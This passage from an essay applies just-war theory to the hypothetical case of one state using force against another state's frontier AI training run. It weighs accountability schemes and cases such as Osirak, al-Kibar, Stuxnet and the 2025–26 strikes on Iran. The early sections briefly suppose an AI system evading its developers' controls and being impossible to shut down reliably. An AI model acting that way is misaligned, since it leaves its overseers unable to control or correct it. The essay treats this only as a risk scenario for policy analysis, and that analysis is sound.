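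State A's original complaint is closer to the laboratory case. The company in B has not started its run, many of its scientists think the run is safe, and the results could be useful to everyone. The complaint would be more like the reactor case if the developers saw their system evading their controls and kept going. Even then the match would be incomplete, because engineers understand how a reactor overheats and have records of past accidents, while no AI system has caused a global catastrophe.

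If A warns B and shares its evidence, and B's developers cannot answer it, they can no longer say that they did not know about the risk. If they carry on, they are reckless, where before they may have been only negligent. If B's experts do have a reasonable answer, A's claim that the risk is wrongful becomes much weaker. People often impose small risks on foreigners, for instance by flying aircraft over them, and this does not wrong those foreigners when the precautions are reasonable.

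### Certainty instead of nearness

Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that the debate has focused on how near a threat is when it should focus on how certain it is. He imagines one warning of a 5% chance that a neighbour will attack in three days, and another of a 95% chance that it will attack in ten years, where only an immediate strike would make defence possible. The usual distinction between pre-emption and prevention favours striking against the near threat, but Vergara finds it more reasonable to strike against the likely one. He would therefore redefine pre-emption as force against a highly certain threat and prevention as force against an uncertain one. He suspects that writers have concentrated on nearness because people care too much about the near future, and because near events are usually easier to predict.

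Vergara thinks an uncertain threat does not justify preventive war, partly because people have a duty not to take risks that could harm others, such as driving drunk. In the AI case, however, this duty applies to both sides. A would risk a war by attacking, but B may be risking everyone's lives by continuing its AI project.

His two warnings also leave out the size of the harm. McMahan uses expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A 95% chance of a border raid that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of 950 deaths, while a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills 100 million has an expected harm of five million. If only certainty mattered, A could attack over the raid but not over the disaster. A test based on expected harm alone would let A attack over a very small probability if it imagined a large enough disaster. Probability and scale both matter, but neither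 shows that B has done anything to make itself liable.

Some philosophers would refuse to make this calculation. According to Cook's review of the collection *Preemption* (2010), the book's two editors disagree. David Rodin argues that all pre-emptive force is illegitimate because it violates rights. Henry Shue would allow it when it is the last chance to remove a threat that is certain and massive. A's scientists might show that the threat was massive, but they would struggle to show that it was certain.

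McMahan accepts preventive war in principle but thinks the justification almost always fails in practice, because outsiders rarely know what another state will do. A state's leaders disagree with one another, face competing pressures and change their minds. He suggests reading last year's newspapers and counting how many predictions about states came true. If A feared an AI accident in B, it would not have to predict whether B's leaders will attack, but it would still have to predict whether they will stop the run themselves. It would also need to forecast reliably how a new technology will behave.

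Vergara's comparison with a knife helps in judging such forecasts. Buying a knife is very little evidence that a man will stab someone, but grabbing one while shouting threats is a great deal of evidence. Buying a large number of AI chips is like buying the knife, because most companies that do so want to sell a service. If a company's own tests showed that it could not reliably shut its system down, and it removed the remaining limits anyway, that would be much closer to grabbing the knife, even without a threat.

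## How does the Buchanan–Keohane scheme work?

Buchanan and Keohane's case for acting early depends on someone judging the danger correctly, and governments often misjudge dangers or exaggerate them. In *The Preventive Use of Force* they therefore argue that a state can justify preventive war only within a framework of rules and institutions that makes it answer for its claims and its conduct. They use the political scientist Andreas Schedler's idea of accountability, in which a government must tell others what it is doing, justify it, and suffer a penalty for misconduct.

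### Four views they reject

Buchanan and Keohane criticize four simpler positions. One is the blanket prohibition on preventive force, which many just-war theorists accept. It protects countries from unjustified invasion, but it also rules out force when only early action could save people. Buchanan and Keohane think this leaves people at too much risk when terrorists or hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning.

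According to Banta, Buchanan and Keohane argue that existing law, which leaves preventive force to the Security Council, is too strict because a permanent member can veto a justified war for selfish reasons. They also consider it too lax, because when the Council does approve a war, hardly any rules hold the governments that proposed it or voted for it accountable for the results.

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau gave the national-interest view its classic statement. Its supporters think leaders should use preventive force whenever it benefits their own country. They may sincerely believe that a leader's highest moral duty is to the nation, but they give no independent weight to the rights of foreigners, including those a preventive war would kill.

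The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy claimed something narrower, an expanded right of self-defence that let the United States act against threats before they were "fully formed". A government that relies on this right must at least point to a threat, but it decides for itself what counts as one and faces no penalty if it is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of sabotage has the same weakness, because the state that feels threatened decides when a rival's AI project has become intolerable.

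### The contract and the evidence

Suppose state A wants to use force against the training run in state B and agrees to follow the scheme. Before acting, A must sign a contract with a diverse group of states and accept that an impartial body will evaluate its actions afterwards. The group should be diverse because A's close allies may rely on A's intelligence or profit from its lead in AI.

The contract should make honest governments easier to recognize. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof's paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones distrust every seller, so the seller of a good car needs a way to stand out, such as a warranty. A government that says it has secret evidence of a coming catastrophe faces similar distrust. A promise to pay for a mistake is something like a warranty, because a government that doubted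 its own evidence would hesitate to make it.

Credibility also brings financial support. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval, it paid over 80% of the cost itself.

A must then present its evidence to the Security Council. According to Banta, Buchanan expects this step to encourage "principled deliberation" and discourage bluffing. It also requires A to give reasons that other countries could later use against it. Buchanan and Keohane observe that members of the World Trade Organization are reluctant to defend their own trade practices with legal arguments that others could use to justify protectionism. If A told the Council that any training run above a certain size justified force, B could repeat the argument when a company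 in A planned a run that large. A therefore has a reason to base its case on features of B's project that it would also condemn at home.

### Review and penalties

After the war, an impartial body of independent reviewers reports on whether A's factual claims were accurate, whether A justified its action reasonably, and whether its force was proportionate. A faces penalties if the reviewers find against it. Buchanan and Keohane think the Charter's existing duty to report acts of self-defence achieves little, because the state reports on itself, there are no rules for assessing the report, and an unfavourable report has no consequences.

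A permanent member might try to veto a verdict against itself. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt a suggestion by the international lawyer Thomas Franck. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, which any nine of the Council's fifteen members can settle. The Council could decide before the war that votes on the choice of reviewers, their report and any penalties will count as procedural. But permanent members have long claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, so in practice all five would have to agree to Franck's solution in advance.

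If the reviewers find that A's action was unjustified, A must pay compensation. If A has occupied territory, it keeps an occupier's duties under the Fourth Geneva Convention, such as maintaining order and providing food and medical care, but it loses much of its power to make decisions there. Because a strong state might promise all this and then refuse to pay, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put assets in escrow beforehand, with a third party holding them until the reviewers have reported. Their precedent is the 1981 agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis. These agreements created a tribunal for claims between the United States and Iran, and American claimants who won could collect from a fund of Iranian money in a foreign bank.

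The reviewers may instead find that A was right about the danger and acted proportionately. In Buchanan and Keohane's view, A would then have performed a "public service for the world", and the states that had opposed the action could face penalties. According to Banta, states that had not shared the burden of the war might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for enforcing the peace. Buchanan and Keohane compare such states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry arms but must accept comparable burdens and risks, for example as medics. At present a government can veto a justified action with few consequences for itself. The risk of a penalty would give it a reason to study A's evidence before it voted.

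These penalties would work less well for AI. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search the country for weapons. If A wrecked B's chips, reviewers could read the company's plans and safety test results, but they could not see whether the training run would have ended in disaster, because A had stopped it. They would mostly have to judge whether A's fear had been reasonable.

Suppose that another state, C, blocks the action, A holds back, and B's developers lose control of their AI. Everyone would know that C had been wrong, but if the damage was as bad as A's scientists had feared, there might be no functioning institution left to collect the penalty. The threat of a penalty would also have little influence on C beforehand if C did not believe the catastrophe would happen.

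### When the Council refuses

If the Security Council blocks A, the scheme lets A take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hear evidence beforehand and review the action afterwards under its own procedures. Buchanan and Keohane call a version with this second route the "most defensible". A free press and independent courts make it harder for democratic governments to hide weak evidence, at least from their own citizens. The coalition would also put pressure on the Council, because a permanent member that vetoed a strong case would risk losing its influence over what happened next.

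The Security Council veto has a purpose, however. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because he thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that authorizes force after a veto bypasses this safeguard. That might be tolerable when the target is a small country with no powerful protector, but a dispute over frontier AI would probably set the United States against China, which is the kind of conflict Claude had in mind.

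Buchanan and Keohane later lost confidence in the coalition. They came to think that Russia and China would see it as a military alliance against them, and that the resulting hostility could do more harm than the coalition's better decisions would do good. They turned instead to agreements in which a democratic state consents in advance to intervention on its own territory.

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States would have had to sign the contract, show the Council its evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and perhaps place assets in escrow. France, Russia and China opposed the war, so the Council would probably have refused. The United States could then have turned to the democracies, but France would presumably have had a voice there too, so the United States might have failed again.

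If they had succeeded and invaded, the reviewers would then have begun their review. Buchanan and Keohane wrote that nine months after the invasion began, the United States had arguably not shown that Iraq had the weapons or that there had been good reason to think so. If the reviewers had agreed, the United States would have owed compensation and lost much of its control over the occupation. If the reviewers had found the weapons, France and other opponents might have had to help pay for rebuilding Iraq.

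The greatest benefit would have come earlier, if officials who knew their evidence was thin had decided not to risk the penalty. Officials who sincerely believed the weapons existed would have gone ahead, because a penalty deters people from bluffing more than from making honest mistakes. Banta doubts that an invasion meeting all the conditions would have avoided the chaos that followed the real one.

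### Doyle's four standards

Buchanan and Keohane credit Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN assistant secretary-general, with a suggestion that led to one of their proposals. In *Striking First* (2008), the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk about his book of the same name, Doyle argues that the *Caroline* test is too strict and the Bush administration's doctrine too loose. He had looked for cases that met the *Caroline* test and found only one, when the Netherlands acted against an expected Japanese attack in December 1941, and even there he thought the facts were doubtful. He objects to the Bush doctrine because if every state could use force whenever it felt threatened, each would be trying to pre-empt the others' preventive attacks.

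Doyle thinks some threats justify early action even if deterrence works. He believes Saddam Hussein could have been deterred from attacking the United States or Israel. But if Iraq had possessed long-range weapons of mass destruction when it seized Kuwait in 1990, other countries might not have dared to drive it out. Some people similarly fear that a state with superintelligence could take what it wanted and make any rescue too dangerous to attempt.

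Doyle proposes four standards for judging a preventive action:

- Lethality is the amount of harm that the threat would cause if it materialized, in lives and in goods.
- Likelihood is the chance that it will materialize, which Doyle judges partly from the other side's announced threats and past aggression.
- Legitimacy covers the just-war requirements that the response be proportionate and use the minimum force necessary, along with deliberation among states.
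- Legality concerns whether the target has broken international law and how closely the response complies with it.

Banta notes that Doyle calls the standards "multiplicative", so a high score on one can make up for a lower score on another. Taken literally, the word also implies that a zero on any standard would make the whole case fail. Doyle warns that the standards are not a recipe, and he intends them to improve deliberation.

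Doyle tests the standards on past cases. According to Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, he finds that the sanctions on apartheid South Africa, the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and American action against al-Qaeda in 1998 met them. The invasion of Iraq did not, and an attack on Iran would not have met them either, given the information available in 2008. Doyle thinks the invasion of Iraq was unnecessary because UN sanctions were already working. He also thinks the Cuban missile crisis justified a blockade but not an invasion, which would have done far more damage to Cuba's sovereignty.

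State A's complaint would score high on lethality, but the likelihood of the harm is in dispute. The complaint is also weak on legality because B has broken no agreement, unlike a state that builds nuclear weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Doyle's view of Cuba suggests that A should exhaust milder measures, such as cutting off B's supply of chips, before it considers a missile strike.

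Doyle illustrates his procedure with an example. A terrorist group that has attacked American embassies obtains a nuclear weapon and announces that it intends to harm the United States, and the country sheltering it refuses to act. The president informs Congress and presents the evidence to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoes action that the Council ought to have authorized, the president asks Congress to declare war, makes a last attempt at diplomacy, and then orders a limited strike that avoids civilian casualties as far as possible. Afterwards, a national commission and another appointed by the Council investigate the president's actions.

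Doyle, like Buchanan and Keohane, wants evidence before the war and review after it. But under his procedure the state that wants to fight decides whether the veto was illegitimate, and only that state's legislature can stop it. Buchanan and Keohane would make the state persuade other governments. Doyle relies on the commissions' findings to deter irresponsible leaders, while Buchanan and Keohane add a financial penalty. Doyle's procedure is easier to set up, but it would do less to restrain A, whose legislators might be as anxious as its president to stay ahead of B.

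### Could such institutions work?

The legal philosopher Matthew Lister thinks Buchanan assumes away the hardest problem, which is knowing whether a preventive war is necessary. In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011), he compares the argument for preventive war to the ticking-bomb argument for torture, because both work only if we stipulate that officials know what they would need to know. Buchanan supposes that good institutions will supply this knowledge and then finds the remaining objections weak. Lister replies that civilians almost always die even in "pinpoint" attacks, whereas nobody is likely to be as certain that a preventive war is necessary. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to relax the traditional rule against preventive war.

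He doubts that institutions could meet this burden. A state considering war has an incentive to reach the wrong answer and is likely to hold back some of what it knows. Involving more governments does not guarantee a better decision, since groups can reason badly too. Buchanan suggests excluding states that have recently committed serious human rights violations, but Lister thinks this would rule out nearly all the states that might use the institution, including the United States.

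According to Banta, Buchanan responds to doubts about accuracy by arguing that critics take present incentives for granted, while the accountability scheme might change them. This is a fair reply to the charge that states will lie, because a government that has put its own money at risk has a reason to tell the truth. It is less convincing about secrecy. A could present only true statements and leave out the reports that cast doubt on them, and reviewers could detect the omission only if A opened its intelligence files. Even if A was right about the danger, its best evidence might come from a spy inside B's company, and A would then have to choose between making a weak public case and losing its source.

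Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce the rules. According to Banta, the historian of political thought Richard Tuck and the political theorist Nicholas Rengger argue that the scheme would need something close to a world sovereign. Without one, powerful states would join the discussion and then do as they liked. Doyle replies that he relies more on "Grotian international law" than a follower of Thomas Hobbes would. Hobbes believed that agreements have no force without a ruler to impose them, while Hugo Grotius held that law can bind states that have no common ruler. Buchanan replies that powerful states have a reason to accept the rules because they need allies and credibility, and that weaker states will join to restrain the powerful.

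The enormous sums the United States paid in Iraq give Buchanan's reply some support, since they show that acting without approval can be expensive. But the incentive is weaker when a state thinks its survival is at stake. A government that believes a rival is months from superintelligence may care little about its reputation or losing a deposit. It could also act alone with missiles or a cyberattack, which require far less help from allies than an invasion. Escrow remains useful because it doesn't depend on A's good behaviour after the attack, but A would still have to agree to it beforehand.

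Banta cites two critics who object to the coalition of democracies for a different reason. Christian Reus-Smit, a scholar of international relations, warns that such proposals would restore a hierarchy among states, and Peter Sutch, a political theorist, thinks they would give some states "special governance rights". Modern international law treats states as equals largely to limit war between them, and both critics fear the loss of that protection. Doyle's standards raise the same issue because he discounts the threat that liberal states pose to one another.

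Buchanan treats worries about the wider effects of preventive war as reasons for caution, not as proof that it can never be justified. He considers the predictions behind them, such as the claim that his proposal would lead to too many wars, at least as speculative as his own prediction that the scheme would work. That may be enough to defend preventive war in principle, but it does little to defend the coalition as a judge of AI projects. If the United States belonged to the coalition and China did not, one of the two main competitors would help decide whether to attack the other, and China could reasonably reject the verdict even if the evidence was good. The coalition would look more impartial if it were equally willing to authorize force against an American project, but it is hard to imagine America's allies voting for that.

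The philosophers David Luban and Henry Shue are more sympathetic. Luban fears that a general permission would license too many wars, and he agrees with making states act through shared institutions. According to Banta, Luban's main criticism is that these institutions do not exist and may not for the foreseeable future. Shue thinks the scheme could help break the cycle in which states attack because they fear a surprise attack, though he says its likely effects need much more study.

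Doyle defends proposing new procedures by arguing that states now have no way to act outside the Council without breaking the rules, so when they do act, they act on instinct and without deliberation. In his reply to Doyle, Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, argued that a state facing a distant threat cannot estimate how much force it will need, and that if it is sure an enemy means to destroy it, its best option may be to use as much force as it can. Doyle answers that a state that expects a review should act more responsibly than one that does not, even if it cannot calculate everything in advance.

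Luban's criticism matters most for what a government may do today. Buchanan and Keohane permit preventive war only within the institutions they describe, so their argument does not permit a state to act without them. A could still meet some of their conditions voluntarily by placing money with a neutral bank, stating publicly what evidence would prove it wrong, and promising access to reviewers chosen by other states. But it could not supply the independent authorization, and if it chose the judges itself, B would have little reason to accept their verdict.

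## What do past strikes on nuclear programmes show?

No state has used preventive force under a scheme like Buchanan and Keohane's. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, in which governments acted against a future danger, as state A would. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveys the nuclear sites that states have bombed or considered bombing, notes that such attacks are rare. Israel, the United States or both were behind every attack described below, though neither government has admitted to the Stuxnet cyberattack. The proposal in *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests checking in each case whether the attacker made a contract with a diverse group of states, showed its evidence to the Security Council before attacking, accepted an impartial review, and faced a penalty if it was wrong.

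### Osirak, 1981

Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, France instead supplied a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, nevertheless declared in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter also reports that in 1979 Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb, but the source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, whose honesty several people familiar with the programme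 have questioned.

Israel therefore had good reason to suspect Saddam's intentions, but its evidence about the reactor was weaker. Israel estimated that Osirak could produce 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, while the French estimated 4, the Iraqis 2, and the CIA 1. Since even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, Iraq would have needed less than eight months to produce enough for one by Israel's estimate, and five years by the CIA's.

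Iraq would also have had to divert plutonium without anyone noticing. Reiter calculates that diverting enough for one bomb meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, while French technicians worked on the site every day. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents suggesting that the European suppliers had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

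According to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, Israel first tried diplomatic pressure, and in 1979 its agents damaged the cores of Iraq's Osirak reactor at a factory in France. Israel warned publicly about the reactor in July 1980. That October, Prime Minister Menachem Begin and the cabinet secretly decided to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

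All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Resolution 487* they called it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. They noted that Iraq had accepted inspections, which the IAEA considered satisfactory, while Israel had never joined the NPT. They also said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", but they imposed no sanctions and Israel never paid compensation.

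Many people credit the Osirak raid with keeping a bomb out of Saddam's hands until the 1991 Gulf War. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues that it only delayed the programme, but for long enough that the war and the sanctions and inspections that followed could end it. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. In her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

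Reiter doubts that the 1981 raid on Osirak caused any substantial delay, because the reactor would not have produced a bomb anyway. He reports that Iraq's programme afterwards grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, to work on it. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Some of this evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who may have wanted to play down their work before 1981, but the reactor's technical limits do not depend on their word.

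Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor would have failed the Buchanan–Keohane tests. Israel made no contract and did not ask the Security Council to authorize an attack, and the Council would probably have refused, given the IAEA's testimony. The Council's vote twelve days after the raid was a kind of review, but it carried no penalty. If Israel had put money in escrow, Iraq might have received the redress that the Council said it was entitled to.

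A later review could instead have erred in Israel's favour. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which seemed to prove Israel right. But if Braut-Hegghammer is correct, Israel's attack had helped to create that programme. Reviewers would therefore have had to judge the attack by what Iraq was doing in 1981, not by what it did in response.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

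On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Photographs that Israel had obtained from inside it showed a reactor closely resembling the one North Korea used to make plutonium for weapons. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore refused Israel's request that the United States bomb it, and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel's security cabinet then authorized the raid.

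Syria admitted no deaths, and nobody has established a reliable toll. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence probably made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate, because he had no public humiliation to answer. Syria complained to the United Nations but did not press for action, which would have drawn attention to what it had been building. It cleared the ruins and put up another building in their place. Arab governments said little, and the Security Council passed no resolution.

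The main criticism came from the IAEA, whose director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, objected that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could examine it and that the United States had withheld its intelligence until April 2008. Inspectors visited the cleared site once and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

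There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor. The Belfer Center brief suggests that a state in the early stages of nuclear research may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. The brief mentions al-Kibar only in passing, but this explanation fits Syria, which had depended on North Korean help. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made another attempt harder. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, thinks the raid only delayed Syria's ambitions. Even so, al-Kibar is the best case for the claim that a single strike can have a lasting effect.

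Israel's evidence might have persuaded an impartial body that Syria was hiding a reactor, though perhaps not that a bomb would follow. But Israel made its case only to a few allies. It feared that Syria would protect the site if warned, or load the reactor with fuel, after which bombing could have spread radiation. The Buchanan–Keohane scheme requires the disclosure that Israel thought would defeat the operation. The IAEA's finding came closer to an impartial review than anything that followed Osirak, but it took almost four years and dealt with Syria's conduct, not Israel's.

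### Stuxnet, 2010

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's plant at Natanz. Centrifuges enrich uranium by concentrating the form of the metal that a reactor or a bomb needs. Iran had kept the plant secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005, and from 2006 the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapons design in 2003. The attackers therefore had good evidence that Iran was breaking its obligations, but much weaker evidence that it was building a bomb.

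The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created the Stuxnet worm together, and that George W. Bush had approved the operation and Barack Obama had continued it. It caused no known deaths. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran but many in other countries. It did little harm to them because it was designed to act only on particular equipment, but thousands of uninvolved owners still had to remove it.

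Other governments barely reacted. The Security Council did not debate the attack, and Iran did not respond with open force, although American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company. Obama administration officials privately estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by eighteen months to two years, while sceptics think the effect was small because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran continued to enrich uranium and accepted limits in a 2015 agreement with six powers.

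The Security Council had at least judged Iran's programme before the operation. But it had responded with sanctions and had not authorized force or sabotage, so its judgment did not give the United States or Israel permission to act. While both governments refused to admit the operation, no impartial body could review it or collect a penalty, and the owners of the infected computers had nobody to claim against.

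### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

By mid-2025 Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement, which the United States had left in 2018. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, estimated that Iran could make up to ten bombs from this stock if it decided to. Israel said Iran was secretly deciding to do so. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and Grossi said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

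On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time since 2005. The same day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing Iran that day. Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet that weekend.

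Israel's security cabinet approved the campaign. On 22 June President Donald Trump ordered American aircraft to bomb three nuclear sites without first asking Congress or the Security Council for authorization. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead in the twelve-day war, including civilians and over a dozen nuclear scientists whom Israel had targeted. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

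Other states were much more divided than in 1981. Russia and China condemned the attacks, while the G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council met but passed no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one. Grossi said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but did not condemn the attackers. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed in July. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes.

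Officials also disagreed about what the bombing had achieved. Trump said it had obliterated the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said it was many years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching again within months, though on a smaller scale.

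These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges takes years, but a state that still has 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium may need only one small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. Reuters reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), however, the IAEA's estimate describes the uranium stock as of 13 June 2025, and inspectors cannot establish its present size, composition or location.

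The legal argument was mostly about whether the threat was imminent. The American government told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end the threat that it would obtain a nuclear weapon. Defenders of Israel added that this was Israel's last good chance to act against a government that had long called for its destruction. Some also argued that the two countries had been in an armed conflict since their exchanges of missiles in 2024, so Israel needed no new justification. Critics such as Gill and Milanovic replied that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, let alone to use one. They argued that its stock of uranium showed only capability, as Iraq's reactor had in 1981, and that the Council had found capability insufficient to justify a strike then.

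The Buchanan–Keohane tests were easier to attempt in this case than in any of the others. The IAEA had measured the stock, and its board had just ruled against Iran, so Israel and the United States could have taken an impartial body's findings to the Security Council, but neither tried. Russia and China would probably have blocked them, but would have had to explain why. The bombing then made a proper review much harder, because reviewers would have relied on inspectors, and Iran no longer admitted them to the bombed sites.

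### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again during another round of negotiations. They killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600. The fighting has since paused and resumed, and the war had not ended by early December.

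The 2026 war shows at most that the attackers did not think their strikes of June 2025 had ended the nuclear danger. Trump had said the sites were obliterated, but in February 2026 he announced that Iran had restarted its programme. The war does not prove that Iran was about to build a bomb, because the attackers also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and overthrow its government, and American officials gave shifting and sometimes conflicting reasons for attacking.

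A defender of the strikes could answer that nobody expected one campaign to work forever, and that Iran lost most of its enrichment capacity in the meantime. That is a real gain, but its value depends on what governments do with the time. In her 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes would be a lasting solution. She recommended offering the target something it wanted in return for giving up its weapons option. She also warned that a state like Iran, which could make bomb material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb, might speed up its programme if attacked.

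That has not visibly happened, since Iran had neither tested nor announced a bomb by November 2026. But outsiders now know much less about its programme. In June Grossi promised that inspectors would return (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but by November they still had not reached the bombed sites. By then the war had brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The IAEA did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

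Iran and Western governments blame each other for the halt in inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*). Iran had already told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Iran had restricted inspectors before 2025, so the strikes did not create its secrecy, but they gave it a better excuse for refusing inspections and ended the visit that might have shown what was at Isfahan.

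### Changing moral verdicts

Opinion of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor became more favourable long before anyone had good evidence of its effects. According to *The Future of Preemption* (*The American Interest*, 2005), governments often used force without authority during the Cold War, at least 200 times by one count, but still widely agreed that force was wrong unless an attack was truly imminent. That agreement weakened when the Soviet Union collapsed and the risk of a superpower war receded. The political scientist Robert Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the raid came to seem "respectable". Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary in 1991, thanked the pilots for making the Gulf War easier, and Bill Clinton later praised the raid.

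After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Israel adopted the Begin Doctrine. Under this policy, according to the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981*, Israel will do whatever is necessary to keep hostile governments in the Middle East from obtaining nuclear arms. Israeli and American officials cited Osirak when they considered bombing Iran in 2004. If Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer are right, the strike may not have been the success those officials thought it was.

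The better moral argument for the Osirak raid is the Israeli government's claim that it had to strike before the reactor contained radioactive fuel, because bombing it later could have contaminated Baghdad. The raid killed eleven people, while a later attack might have harmed thousands. Walzer, who generally rejects preventive war, noted in 2002 that people sometimes defend the raid this way, as the only reasonable response to a threat that was not yet imminent. But the argument assumes that Israel would eventually have had to attack. If French technicians and a fuel cut-off could have stopped Iraq from diverting nuclear material to weapons, the deaths were unnecessary.

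The reputation of the raid on al-Kibar has also improved. Islamic State later seized much of the surrounding region, and Israeli officials argue that without the raid it might have captured a reactor. That is a real benefit, but nobody planned for it in 2007, so it does little to show whether the decision was justified at the time. Stuxnet's defenders argue that breaking centrifuges was better than an air war. The comparison is fair if bombing was the likely alternative, but the United States and Israel eventually bombed Natanz as well.

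The critics' main argument is what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox. As the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes it, an attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less secure in the long run. Osirak may fit this description, but al-Kibar does not seem to. It is too early to tell for Iran, because the outcome depends on uranium that inspectors cannot find.

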